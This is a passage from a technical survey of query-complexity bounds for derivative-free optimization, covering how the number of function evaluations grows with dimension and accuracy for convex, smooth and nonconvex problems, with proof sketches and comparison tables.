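is exactly 1, because the cubic terms cancel. Akhavan and colleagues get a similar effect from a single pair per step. They choose the distance at random and multiply the difference by a polynomial in that distance, so that the lower-order errors cancel on average.

The bias is then of order L_βμ^(β−1), while the noise part of the squared length is still of order d²σ²/μ². Balancing them as before, with α = L_β = 1, gives an error of order (d²σ²/k)^((β−1)/β), or

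**d²σ²·ε^(−β/(β−1))**

queries. The power of 1/ε falls from 2 at β = 2 towards 1 as β grows, but the factor of d² remains.

Until October 2026 it was unclear whether smoother functions required d². The best lower bound for strongly convex functions contained only d^(β/(β−1)), and it came from sums of one-variable functions, for which that power of d is enough. *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) and an independent paper by Zhang and colleagues then proved that d² is necessary for every fixed β above 2. An automated research system built on the language model GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the work on the second paper.

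The table gives the orders for d = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, leaving out constants that depend on β.

| Order β | Power of 1/ε | Older lower bound | Order now proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| 3 | 1.5 | 32 million | 1 billion |
| 4 | 1.33 | 4.6 million | 460 million |
| 10 | 1.11 | 360,000 | 170 million |

### Why d² is necessary

Both proofs use a quadratic with a small linear term that depends on d hidden signs v₁, …, v_d. Near the origin, the function is f(x) = ‖x‖² − (s/√d)⟨v, x⟩. The linear term shrinks smoothly to zero by distance r, so queries farther out give no information about the signs. The minimizer is sv/(2√d). Returning a point with the wrong sign in one coordinate adds at least s²/(8d) to the error, so if a fixed fraction of the signs are wrong, the error is of order s².

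Flipping sign j changes the value at x by at most 2s|xⱼ|/√d. The squares of these changes add up to at most 4s²r²/d over all d signs, so a query can make the change large for one sign but not for all at once. On average, one query provides evidence of at most 4s²r²/(d²σ²) per sign. After k queries, many signs remain uncertain if s·r is below the order of dσ/√k.

Smoothness limits how abruptly the tilt can fade, so s can be at most of order r^(β−1). The largest allowed s makes s·r of order r^β, and setting this equal to dσ/√k gives an error of order s² = (d²σ²/k)^((β−1)/β), which matches the upper bound. With fewer than about d² queries (for σ = 1), no method can guarantee an error below some constant that doesn't depend on d.

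The bound holds however many queries run in parallel, but Loginov and colleagues show that a method can attain the optimal order in about √κ·log(1/ε) rounds, like accelerated gradient descent with exact gradients. Their method measures slopes along all the axes of a randomly rotated coordinate system and averages more of these measurements as the error shrinks. In a test with about 1.3 million queries, it came within 3.5 times the expected noise level in 16 rounds for κ = 10 and 32 rounds for κ = 100.

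### Errors that don't average out

The noise doesn't have to average to zero for these methods to work. The guarantees of Akhavan and colleagues hold even if an opponent who knows all the earlier queries chooses the errors, as long as the errors don't depend on the current random direction or distance. This is because each error multiplies a random direction, and the directions average to zero.

An error that varies systematically with x is more harmful. If a sensor reads increasingly too low as one ingredient increases, the apparent minimum shifts, and repeating the measurement doesn't reveal the problem. Loginov and colleagues show that a fixed error whose slope is at most M can add an error of order M²/α to the result. Reaching accuracy ε therefore requires M to be at most of order √(αε), regardless of the number of queries.

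### A stronger assumption lowers the power of d

The smoothness condition above uses the operator norm, which for β = 3 measures the largest change in curvature along any one direction. The Hilbert–Schmidt norm instead takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries in the matrix of second derivatives. If the curvature changes by 0.01 in each of 10,000 perpendicular directions, the operator norm of the change is 0.01 and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is 1. Requiring the Hilbert–Schmidt norm to stay small is therefore a much stronger assumption in high dimension. For β = 3, a sum of d one-variable functions can still satisfy this assumption with a constant that doesn't grow with d.

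This assumption reduces the bias of a random-direction estimate, which depends on the average change in curvature over all directions. For β = 3, this average is at most 1/√d times the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, so the bias is of order μ²/√d instead of μ², and the method can use a larger μ. Repeating the balance gives (d/ε)^(3/2) queries. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 32 million instead of 1 billion. In 2024, Yu and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds of this order when the number of queries is large enough.

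Loginov and colleagues find the exact power of d for every β above 2. The power is 3/2 when q is even and 2 − (q − 1)/(2(β − 1)) when q is odd, so it is 5/3 for β = 4 and returns to 3/2 for β = 5. In their experiments with 8 to 64 variables, the number of queries grew as d^2.03 on a function designed for the operator norm and as d^1.62 on one designed for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm. Their model predicted exponents of 2.00 and 1.59 for these sizes.

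### The gap for general convex functions

Without strong convexity, a gradient bias of b can add up to bR to the error instead of b²/α, so μ must be smaller. Finite-difference methods then need the following numbers of queries, with all other constants set to 1:

| Assumption | Order of μ | Order of the query count |
|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz | ε | d²/ε⁴ |
| Smooth | √ε | d²/ε³ |
| Smooth of order β | ε^(1/(β−1)) | d²·ε^(−2β/(β−1)) |

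The last bound improves on d²/ε³ only if β is above 3.

Methods from bandit optimization, the field that studies regret, have a better power of ε but a worse power of d. A regret guarantee also bounds the optimization error, because the function value at the average of the queried points is at least as good as the average of their function values. An early method by Agarwal and others in 2011 had an error of order d¹⁶/√k, which corresponds to d³²/ε² queries. Lattimore and György reduced this to d⁹/ε² in 2021. The more recent bandit methods in the comparison by Loginov and colleagues need between d³/ε² and d^(7/2)/ε² queries, up to logarithms.

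Loginov and colleagues also prove a lower bound for convex functions that are smooth of order β:

min{d^(5/2)/ε², d²·ε^(−2(β+1)/β), d²L/ε³}.

It extends a 2026 result by Rajaraman and Han, who showed that Lipschitz functions require d²/ε⁴ queries when ε is at least of order d^(−1/4). The table compares the bounds for d = 10,000, β = 3 and L = R = σ = 1, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Accuracy ε | Lower bound | Finite differences | Bandit methods |
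|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ |
| 0.001 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| 0.000001 | 10²² | 10²⁶ | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |

At low accuracy, finite differences are close to optimal. In sufficiently high dimension, they are optimal up to a constant factor over a range of accuracies if L is at most of order ε^(1−2/β). The upper and lower bounds then both become d²L/ε³. At high accuracy, the gap between the bounds is still large, and no one knows whether the right power of d is 5/2, 3 or something in between.

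## Is the factor of d unavoidable when function values are exact?

For convex functions, the factor of d is unavoidable in the worst case over a wide range of accuracies. If the function is Lipschitz, a method that uses only exact function values needs about d times as many queries as a gradient method needs steps, up to logarithmic factors. The same holds for smooth functions when ε is at least about LR²/d². Both results date from 2026 and also cover randomized methods.

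### One exact value can reveal everything

A gradient contains d numbers and a function value is only one, which suggests that a factor of d is unavoidable but doesn't prove it. A single exact value has infinitely many digits and can depend on every hidden feature of the function.

The lower bounds for noisy values do not carry over to exact values, because a single exact query can solve the hard functions used for paired values. Without noise, these functions have the form f(x) = δ⟨x, v⟩, where δ is known and v is the vector of d hidden signs that the method must find. Suppose d = 3 and the method queries x = (1/2, 1/4, 1/8). The result is δ times ±1/2 ± 1/4 ± 1/8, and the eight possible sums are all different, so the result determines the signs. For example, 0.375δ can only come from +, −, +. One query can reveal 10,000 signs in the same way. With noise, this would fail because the smaller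 terms would be obscured.

Lower bounds for gradient methods do not show that the factor of d is unavoidable either. They typically use functions on which each gradient reveals only one new hidden direction. But a single value at a point with many nonzero coordinates can depend on all the hidden directions, and a method can combine several values to estimate slopes. In 2017, Braun and others proved the best earlier lower bound for randomized methods, which is of order min{d, 1/ε²} for M = R = 1. Their bound allows a query to return anything about the function near the chosen point, including the gradient, so it cannot show that methods restricted to function values need more queries than gradient methods.

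### Two upper bounds for Lipschitz functions

Let M = R = 1. Shamir's symmetric two-point method needs on the order of d/ε² queries. At high accuracy, cutting away parts of the feasible ball that cannot contain the minimizer takes fewer queries.

A subgradient g at x rules out every point y with ⟨g, y − x⟩ > 0, because f is higher there than at x. If x is the centre of gravity of the remaining region, each cut removes at least 1/e of the volume, or about 37%. Shrinking the feasible ball towards the minimizer by a factor of ε/2 gives a copy with (ε/2)^d of the original volume. Since f is convex and varies by at most 2 over the ball, it is within ε of its minimum everywhere in the copy. Once the remaining region has less volume than the copy, some cut must have removed a point of the copy. The centre used for that cut has a value at least as low as that point, so it is also within ε of the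 minimum. Reaching this volume takes about 2.2·d·log(2/ε) cuts.

Each cut needs a subgradient, which coordinate differences can approximate well from about d function values if the method first shifts its base point at random to avoid kinks. The total is therefore about d² values, ignoring logarithmic factors. Lee, Sidford and Vempala (2017), in *Efficient Convex Optimization with Membership Oracles*, proved a bound of this order even when the method can learn about the feasible set only by checking whether individual points belong to it. For a known feasible set, Protasov found a deterministic method in 1996 that needs on the order of d²·log(d + 1)·log(1/ε) values.

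Ignoring logarithms, d/ε² and d² are equal at ε = 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000. The logarithms in Protasov's bound lower the crossover to about 0.001, if the constants are similar.

### The lower bound for Lipschitz functions

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues proved that any randomized method needs at least

**c · d·min{d, 1/ε²} / log(min{d, 1/ε²})**

queries to reach error ε with probability at least ½, for some constant c, all large enough d and all small enough ε. The table compares this with the better of the two upper bounds for d = 10,000. It keeps the logarithms and omits the constants.

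| Accuracy ε | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 220,000 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 11 million | 100 million |
| 0.001 | 11 million | 6.4 billion |
| 0.000001 | 11 million | 13 billion |

The bounds are close at low accuracy, but at high accuracy the logarithms separate them by a factor of several hundred or more. The result therefore determines the power of d but leaves the number of queries quite uncertain.

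The hard function is a maximum of k random linear pieces,

f(x) = max{⟨a₁, x⟩, …, ⟨a_k, x⟩},

where the hidden vectors aᵢ are independent and Gaussian, with lengths close to 1. (The proof cuts off the rare vectors longer than 2.) In high dimension such vectors are almost perpendicular to one another, provided k is well below d.

Let s = a₁ + … + a_k. If the vectors were exactly perpendicular and of length 1, the point −s/√k would have length 1 and give every piece the value −1/√k. The minimum of f is therefore of order −1/√k. Since f is the maximum of the pieces, it is at least their average, so f(x) ≥ ⟨s, x⟩/k for every x. To get close to the minimum, a method must return a point x with ⟨s, x⟩ of order −√k. Since s has length about √k, that point must have a substantial component along −s.

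The remaining step is to measure how much a query reveals about s. Before any queries, the best estimate of s is zero. For a single Gaussian vector a and a unit vector x, the exact value of ⟨a, x⟩ determines the component of a along x, which has a mean square of about 1/d. It reveals nothing about the d − 1 directions orthogonal to x. The digit trick fails because the components vary continuously and independently.

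The maximum of k pieces reveals slightly more, because the largest piece typically has a value of about √(2·log(k)/d) along x, which makes its square larger by a factor of order log k. The maximum also shows that every other piece is smaller, which slightly shifts the estimates of those pieces. Zhang and colleagues prove that these two effects together change the estimate of s by a vector whose mean squared length is at most of order (log k)/d.

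This bound must also hold for later queries, which the method chooses using all earlier answers. The proof gives the method extra information by revealing which piece attained the maximum at each query. The hidden vector for that piece then lies on a known slice of space, and each of the other hidden vectors lies on a known side of a plane. The hidden vectors stay independent, and each remains at least as concentrated around its mean as the original Gaussian, so the same bound applies at every step.

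Successive changes in the best estimate are uncorrelated, so their mean squared lengths add. After T queries, the estimate's mean squared length is at most of order T·log(k)/d. The squared length of s is about k, so T must be at least of order dk/log k before the estimate captures a fixed share of s. The unknown part of s is spread over so many directions that the method's answer will almost certainly not align with it by chance.

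With d = 10,000 and k = 100, for instance, the limit on the squared length is about 0.0005 per query, and the target is of order 100. This gives about 220,000 queries, the first entry in the table.

A method that makes too few queries has an error of at least about 0.11/√k with probability at least ¾, where k is the number of pieces. To make this error larger than ε, the proof takes k proportional to min{d, 1/ε²}. Once ε falls below 1/√d, the proof cannot use more pieces because d dimensions cannot hold more than d nearly perpendicular vectors. The lower bound therefore stops growing at the same accuracy, up to logarithmic factors, at which cutting planes start to need fewer queries than the two-point method.

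The result also covers randomized methods, because the function is drawn at random, independently of the method's queries. A randomized method is a random choice among deterministic ones, so if every deterministic method usually fails on this distribution, it does too. Querying outside the ball would not help, since f(cx) = c·f(x) for every positive c.

### An independent proof for deterministic methods

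Also in July 2026, *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) proved that deterministic methods need on the order of d²/log d queries to reach accuracy 10⁻⁷/√d, which is 10⁻⁹ for d = 10,000. The best previous lower bound for this accuracy was of order d.

Each of Kerger's functions is also a maximum of linear pieces, with d/2 pieces that each have a hidden vector of d/2 coordinates. An imaginary opponent answers the queries without committing to one function. For each hidden vector, the opponent keeps the set of all vectors that still fit the answers. Each query either fixes one linear combination of one hidden vector's coordinates or removes at most a fraction 1/(2d) of the volume of the sets. The hidden vectors contain d²/4 unknown numbers in total, so many of the sets are still wide after a small multiple of d²/log d queries. The opponent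 can then choose two functions that fit every answer but have minimizers far apart, and the method's output is wrong for at least one of them.

This argument does not cover randomized methods, because the opponent chooses the function based on the method's queries. It also does not apply to the range where the cost is d/ε². Kerger extends it to problems with n additional variables that can only be 0 or 1. These problems require about 2ⁿ·d² queries, so, up to logarithmic factors, no method beats solving the continuous problem separately for every setting of those variables.

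Kerger writes that the language model GPT 5.6 Sol Pro, rather than Kerger, solved the problem. The model first obtained a bound of about d² at the much higher accuracy of order d⁻³ and then improved it. The proof assistant Lean has checked the lower bound.

### Smooth functions: one hidden direction at a time

For smooth functions, accelerated gradient descent with coordinate differences needs about 2(d + 1)√(LR²/ε) queries. The linear pieces above meet at kinks, so they cannot be used to prove that this query count is optimal. Rounding off the kinks would make the function smooth, but a single function value might then contain information about many pieces at once.

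*Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization* (September 2026) solves this problem for deterministic methods that query only inside a known ball. Its hard function contains a chain of m hidden directions. Until a method has made progress along one direction, the function's values do not depend on the later ones at all, even after smoothing.

The proof runs the method for d/4 queries, then chooses the next hidden direction perpendicular to all of them. This choice does not change any of the answers, so one fixed function is consistent with them all. A gradient method could discover one direction per step, but a method that sees only function values needs on the order of d queries for each. With fewer than dm/8 queries, the error is at least LR²/(131,072·m²).

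Each new direction must also be nearly perpendicular to all the older queries, and this is possible only if m³·log d is at most of order d. The resulting lower bound is of order

d · min{√(LR²/ε), (d/log d)^(1/3)}.

For d = 10,000, ignoring constants, it stops growing once LR²/ε reaches about 100. An automated research system built on GPT-5.6 Sol did nearly all the work on this paper as well.

### Smooth functions: an unknown matrix

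In concurrent work, Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, covered a much wider range of accuracies. They proved that for ε ≤ LR²/32, any method that succeeds with probability at least ⅔ on every L-smooth convex function needs at least

**max{5d/16, (d/4096)·min{d, √(LR²/ε)}}**

queries. The method may be randomized and may query any point, however far away. For d = 10,000 the second term keeps growing until LR²/ε reaches 100 million.

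The proof uses only quadratic functions,

f(x) = ½⟨x, Wx⟩ − ⟨u, x⟩,

where u is a known vector of length 1 and W is an unknown symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. The minimizer is W⁻¹u. Since the method knows u, a value of f gives it the number

⟨x, Wx⟩ = sum of W_ij·xᵢ·xⱼ over all i and j.

The products xᵢxⱼ are known too, so each value is one linear equation in the entries of W.

To make W random, let W = XᵀX, where X is a (d + m) × d matrix of independent standard normal entries. W is then called a Wishart matrix. If m is much smaller than d, some eigenvalues of W are tiny, so W⁻¹ is very large in directions the queries have not revealed. The ratio k = d/m controls how small these eigenvalues are.

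The rescaled inverse Z = (m − 1)W⁻¹ has the identity matrix as its average, so before any queries the best estimate of Zu is u, which has length 1. The true Zu has a mean squared length of at least k, so most of it is still unknown. Minimizing f accurately means finding the direction of Zu, which requires the best estimate to grow to a length of order √k.

Let J be the average of Z given the answers so far. Then Ju is the best estimate of Zu. Dorn and colleagues prove that after q queries the largest eigenvalue of J is at most 2 + 4q/(d + m) on average. The average length of Ju is at most the square root of this bound. For that length to reach √k, the eigenvalue must be of order k, which takes on the order of dk queries.

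The slow growth comes from an exact identity. Let W̄ be the average of W given the answers. The trace of W̄J (the sum of its diagonal entries) starts at (d + m)d and falls by exactly 2 with each independent equation, whichever queries the method chooses. It reaches (m − 1)d after d(d + 1)/2 equations, which determine W completely. Combining this with an inequality between the averages of W and W⁻¹, which holds for every possible set of answers, gives the limit on J.

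The last step of the proof is to choose k, which has two upper limits. At low accuracy, a method can ignore the directions in which f is nearly flat. An error of ε guarantees that the answer is close to the minimizer only if ε is at most LR²/(10,000k²), so k can be at most √(LR²/ε)/100. The random-matrix estimates also require m to be at least 64, which limits k to d/64. Choosing k close to the smaller limit gives the second term of the theorem.

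The term 5d/16 comes from simpler functions, L‖x − Rθ‖²/2, where θ is a random unit vector. A method learns one component of θ from each function value, so the number of values it needs to locate θ is a fixed fraction of d.

The constant 4096 makes the theorem a weak guide to actual query counts. The second term exceeds 5d/16 only when d and √(LR²/ε) are both above 1,280. With d = 10,000 and LR²/ε = 100 million, the theorem gives a lower bound of 24,415 queries, while the upper bound from accelerated gradient descent with coordinate differences is about 200 million. The theorem determines how the number of queries grows with d and ε, but the two bounds still differ by a factor of thousands.

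### Why quadratics never cost more than about d²

A quadratic function has only finitely many coefficients, so a method can determine all of them and then compute the minimizer without further queries. Write f(x) = ½⟨x, Hx⟩ + ⟨b, x⟩ + c, and let eᵢ be the point with 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. Then

- c = f(0),
- bᵢ = (f(eᵢ) − f(−eᵢ))/2,
- H_ii = f(eᵢ) + f(−eᵢ) − 2f(0),
- H_ij = f(eᵢ + eⱼ) − f(eᵢ) − f(eⱼ) + f(0) for i ≠ j.

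This takes one function value at the origin, 2d on the axes and one for each pair of coordinates, for a total of (d + 1)(d + 2)/2.

With two variables, six values are enough. Suppose f is 0 at the origin, −2 at (1, 0), 4 at (−1, 0), 1 at both (0, 1) and (0, −1), and 0 at (1, 1). The formulas give b = (−3, 0), H₁₁ = H₂₂ = 2 and H₁₂ = 1. Setting the gradient to zero gives 2x₁ + x₂ = 3 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 0, so the minimizer is (2, −1), which is not one of the six queried points.

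For d = 1,000, recovering the quadratic in full takes 501,501 values, whatever the accuracy. At lower accuracy, accelerated gradient descent with symmetric coordinate differences needs fewer. These differences give the exact gradient of a quadratic from 2d values, so the method is guaranteed to need at most about 2d·√(2LR²/ε) values. This is less than full recovery takes as long as √(LR²/ε) is below roughly d/6.

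Together, the lower bound and these two methods imply that minimizing a smooth convex quadratic to accuracy ε takes on the order of d·min{d, √(LR²/ε)} function values for every ε up to LR²/32. Yao had already proved in 1975 that deterministic methods need on the order of d² values to find the exact minimizer of a quadratic, but that result has no accuracy parameter and does not cover randomized methods.

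### What is unknown at high accuracy

For general smooth convex functions, the upper and lower bounds have the same order, d·√(LR²/ε), when ε is between LR²/d² and LR²/32. For smaller ε, the lower bound from quadratics stays at d², but a general function can't be recovered from a finite list of coefficients as a quadratic can. The best known upper bound is on the order of d²·log(LR²/ε) function values, achieved by combining coordinate differences with the centre-of-gravity method.

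The table gives the orders for d = 1,000, omitting constants.

| LR²/ε | Lower bound from quadratics | Upper bound, quadratics | Upper bound, all smooth functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10⁶ | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 10⁸ | 1 million | 1 million | 10 million |
| 10¹² | 1 million | 1 million | 28 million |
| 10²⁴ | 1 million | 1 million | 55 million |

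Some growth with accuracy is unavoidable. Dorn and colleagues build a function with hidden details at ever smaller scales. They start from a quadratic and add a slight tilt in a hidden direction inside a ball. The tilt fades out towards the edge of the ball and moves the minimizer without changing the curvature near it. They add another tilt in a new hidden direction inside a much smaller ball around the new minimizer, then repeat the step.

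Queries outside a small ball give no information about the tilts inside it, and finding each ball takes on the order of d queries. If the function only has to be convex and smooth, each ball can be 128 times smaller than the one before, so each additional level corresponds to an error about 16,000 times smaller. The number of levels therefore grows as log(LR²/ε), which gives a lower bound of order d·log(LR²/ε) queries.

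No one has determined whether the logarithm should multiply d, d² or something in between. In high dimension, the gap is mostly of theoretical interest. With d = 1,000, the term d·log(LR²/ε) exceeds d² only if ε is below about 10⁻⁴³⁴·LR². At any realistic accuracy, the upper and lower bounds therefore differ only by constant and logarithmic factors.

### Strongly convex functions

If f is also α-strongly convex, with κ = L/α, the same random quadratics give a lower bound of

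max{5d/16, (d/4096)·min{d, √κ, √(LR²/ε)}}

for ε up to LR²/32. Nesterov and Spokoiny's accelerated method needs on the order of d·√κ·log(LR²/ε) queries. When κ is at most d² and ε is at most αR², the two bounds differ only by the logarithm and constants. The factor of d is therefore necessary here too.

When κ is at most 2, the dependence on accuracy is also settled for ε up to LR²/16,384. The cost is then of order

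d · (1 + log(LR²/ε)/log((κ + 1)/(κ − 1))).

The upper bound comes from gradient descent, with the gradient estimated by finite differences along each coordinate. Each step uses d + 1 function values and multiplies the distance to the minimizer by about (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). For κ = 2 this ratio is 1/3, so with d = 1,000 and LR²/ε = 1 million the method needs seven steps, or 7,007 values. As κ approaches 1, the logarithmic term disappears because the curvature is then known exactly and d + 1 values determine the whole function.

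For larger κ, Dorn and colleagues leave open how the number of queries depends on d, κ and ε together. With d = 1,000, κ = 10,000 and LR²/ε = 10¹², the lower bound is of order 100,000 queries and the accelerated method's guarantee is of order 2.8 million, leaving out constants. If f is known to be quadratic, recovering its coefficients takes 501,501 function values, so the accelerated method's guarantee is not always the best available.

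## Does the factor of d survive without convexity?

The factor of d survives, but the guarantees are weaker. Without convexity, the known methods look for a point where the function is nearly flat instead of a minimum. They still need about d times as many queries as gradient methods need steps. Two papers from October 2026 show that this factor is unavoidable in the worst case when the function is sampled at random.

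The question matters for the image attack because a classifier's scores are generally not convex in the pixels. Many networks also contain ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and so create kinks in the scores. Lin, Zheng and Jordan (2022), in *Gradient-Free Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, note that it is intractable in general to approximate the global minimum of a nonconvex function, or even to check whether a given point is a local minimum.

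### Looking for a small gradient

For smooth functions, the usual goal is a point with ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε, so in this section ε limits the size of the gradient rather than the error in function value. The bounds contain Δ, the largest possible gap between the starting value and the lowest value of f, instead of the radius R.

The upper bound for exact values follows from the earlier analysis of a single step, which did not use convexity. A gradient step lowers f by at least ‖g‖²/(2L), and a two-point step lowers it by at least ‖g‖²/(2L(d + 2)) on average when μ is practically zero. The total decrease cannot exceed Δ. The average squared gradient therefore falls to ε² within 2LΔ/ε² gradient steps or

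**2(d + 2)LΔ/ε²**

two-point steps. For d = 1,000, L = Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 gradient steps or 200,400 two-point steps. Nesterov proved a bound of this order in the 2011 preprint, with a constant about eight times as large.

Acceleration does not improve the power of ε here. Carmon and others proved that 1/ε² steps are necessary in the worst case, even for methods that use higher derivatives.

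Function values alone do not show which of the method's points has the smallest gradient. Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, therefore return a randomly chosen point from the run, whose expected squared gradient norm is an average over the run. For a more reliable answer, they repeat the run several times, estimate the gradient at each returned point from many extra pairs of function values, and keep the point with the smallest estimate.

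Their main result concerns paired values. Let σ² bound the variance of the sampled gradient. Sampling adds about dσ² to the estimate's mean squared length, and this term does not shrink near a flat point. With step size η, the average squared gradient after k steps is then at most about

Δ/(ηk) + Lηdσ²/2,

apart from terms already present with exact values. The best η makes this √(2dLΔσ²/k), so reaching ε² takes on the order of **d·LΔσ²/ε⁴** steps. In the example above with σ = 1, that is about 20 million. Ghadimi and Lan write the bound as d/ε² because their ε limits the squared gradient.

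### Stationary points of functions with kinks

A function with kinks may not have a small gradient even near its minimum. The slope of |x|, for example, is −1 or 1 everywhere except at the minimum. Lin and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee finding a nearly flat point of a Lipschitz function in finite time. Even getting within a small fixed distance of such a point can take a number of queries exponential in d.

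They therefore use a weaker goal, which goes back to Goldstein in 1977. A point x is **(δ, ε)-Goldstein stationary** if some weighted average of the gradients at points within distance δ of x has length at most ε. For |x|, the point 0.05 qualifies with δ = 0.1, because slopes of −1 and 1 both occur within that distance and average to zero. The top of a ridge qualifies for the same reason. If f is L-smooth, its gradient at such a point has length at most ε + Lδ, so choosing δ = ε/L gives a bound of 2ε, which is twice that of the ordinary goal.

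### How the power of d fell to 1

Nesterov gave the first bound for nonconvex functions with kinks, but it applies only to the gradient of the Gaussian-smoothed function. For M = Δ = 1, the number of steps is of order d³/(δε⁴), where δ is the typical distance over which the smoothing averages.

Lin and colleagues average f over a ball of radius δ instead. The gradient of the averaged function at x is an average of gradients of f within δ of x. If it is small, x is Goldstein stationary, so a method for smooth functions can do the rest. As in the convex case, the averaged function's smoothness constant is of order √d·M/δ and the symmetric estimate's mean squared length is of order dM². Using these in place of L and dσ² in the bound for smooth functions gives

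d^(3/2)·M³Δ/(δε⁴).

The extra √d comes from the smoothness constant. Since optimizing convex functions with kinks or smooth nonconvex functions multiplies the query cost by only a factor of d, they concluded that optimizing nonconvex functions with kinks is "likely to be intrinsically harder".

*Faster Gradient-Free Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Luo, 2023) improved the power of ε but not that of d. Its method keeps a running gradient estimate and updates it by measuring how the gradient changes from one point to the next, using the same sample at both points.

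Kornowski and Shamir (2023), in *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, avoided the extra √d by looking for a Goldstein stationary point of the averaged function. The factor had looked unavoidable because the cost of smooth methods contains the product of the estimate's variance and the smoothness constant. The variance is of order d when the estimate uses a fixed number of values, and the smoothness constant is of order at least √d for any efficient smoothing. Kornowski and Shamir average f over a ball of radius δ/2 and also use radius δ/2 for the Goldstein condition. A point that meets this condition is (δ, ε)-stationary for f, because averaging the averaged function's gradients within δ/2 gives an average of gradients of f within δ/2 + δ/2 = δ.

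This helps because methods for finding Goldstein points don't need smoothness. They depend on the Lipschitz constant, which averaging does not increase. Kornowski and Shamir use one by Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona, which works as follows:

1. Each move has length at most D. The change in value along a move is the average slope along it times its length, so a gradient estimate at a random point of the move predicts the change correctly on average, however sharply the function bends.
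2. The method groups its moves into blocks of m = δ/(2D), so that all the points in a block lie within δ/2 of their average.
3. An online learning rule chooses the moves. Over each block it does nearly as well as the best fixed move in hindsight. If the block's average gradient has length a, that fixed move would lower the value by mDa. The rule falls short of this by at most the order of D·s·√m, where s² is the estimate's mean squared length.
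4. The total decrease is at most about Δ. After k moves, the average of a over the blocks is therefore at most of order Δ/(Dk) + s/√m.

Choosing D of order δε²/s² brings both terms down to ε after about s²Δ/(δε³) moves. With s² of order dM², the number of queries is of order

**d·M²Δ/(δε³).**

The table compares the orders for d = 1,000, M = Δ = 1 and δ = ε = 0.1.

| Source | Order | Queries |
|---|---|---|
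| Nesterov, smoothed function only | d³/(δε⁴) | 100 trillion |
| Lin and colleagues | d^(3/2)/(δε⁴) | 3.2 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | d^(3/2)/(δε³) | 320 million |
| Kornowski and Shamir | d/(δε³) | 10 million |

The last bound also holds for paired values if M² bounds the mean squared Lipschitz constant of the sampled functions. The power of d rises again when the noise has heavier tails. *Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Nonsmooth Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) gives a guarantee that assumes only that the noise has a bounded moment of order p, where p may be below 2. The power of d in this guarantee is p/(2(p − 1)), which is 1 for p = 2 and 1.5 for p = 1.5.

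### Do the costs of dimension and accuracy multiply?

Before Kornowski and Shamir published their bound, others had proved that its dependence on d and its dependence on accuracy were each necessary. But those proofs used different problems, so together they imply only the larger of the two lower bounds. For smooth functions with d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, for example, d and 1/ε⁴ are both 10,000, so the separate bounds require only about 10,000 queries, whereas the product d/ε⁴ is 100 million.

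A method might need to search all d dimensions only once. If the gradients at all points lay along the same few hidden directions, it could find those directions with about d queries and then search only among them. Proving a joint lower bound therefore requires a function that forces the method to search all the dimensions repeatedly.

In *Joint Lower Bounds for Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization on Euclidean Balls*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found such a function for methods confined to a ball and proved a lower bound of order d·G²Δ/(δε³), where G² bounds the mean squared Lipschitz constant of the sampled functions. An automated research system again did nearly all the work. Their function contains a steady downward slope that continues forever outside the ball, so it lacks the lowest value over the whole space that the upper bounds require.

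Xia and Yuan (2026), in *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization*, removed the restriction to a ball. In their setting, f is an L-smooth average of finitely many sample functions. A query names a sample function and a point, and returns that function's exact value there. The only noise comes from the differences between samples. The method may return to the same sample as often as it likes, query any point and use randomness. This is more generous than paired values, so the lower bound applies to paired values too. To find a gradient of length at most ε with probability at least ⅔ on every such problem, a method needs on average, in the worst case, at least

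**c · d·G²·min{LΔ, G²}/ε⁴**

queries, for some constant c.

The theorem requires d to be at least of order (B/ε²)·log(2 + BG²/ε⁴), where B = min{LΔ, G²}. With LΔ = G = 1, this threshold is about 900 for ε = 0.1 and 180,000 for ε = 0.01, times an unspecified constant. The bound on a ball needs only a logarithmic number of dimensions.

When LΔ is at most G², the new bound has the same order as Kornowski and Shamir's upper bound with δ proportional to ε/L. The two factors do multiply in this setting. The result does not settle the problem Ghadimi and Lan studied, because they assume that every sample function is L-smooth, while Xia and Yuan assume smoothness only for the average. Methods that reuse samples can reduce the power of 1/ε from 4 to 3 under extra conditions on the samples.

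### Why the method has to keep searching

Xia and Yuan's function has about LΔ/ε² stages, and its gradient norm stays above ε until the method completes them all. To complete a stage, the method must query near a point whose position depends on a new hidden direction. Finding that direction takes on the order of dG²/ε² queries, and until then the function values contain almost no information about later stages. Multiplying the number of stages by the queries per stage gives the bound.

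The main difficulty in the proof is that a method could evaluate one sample at several points to cancel its noise. If the noise were linear in x, for example, computing f(x + s) − 2f(x) + f(x − s) on a single sample would remove it and still measure the curvature of f, which could reveal the hidden direction. The proof prevents this by building the noise from the same components as the part of f that depends on the direction, so any combination of values that cancels the noise also cancels the information about the direction.

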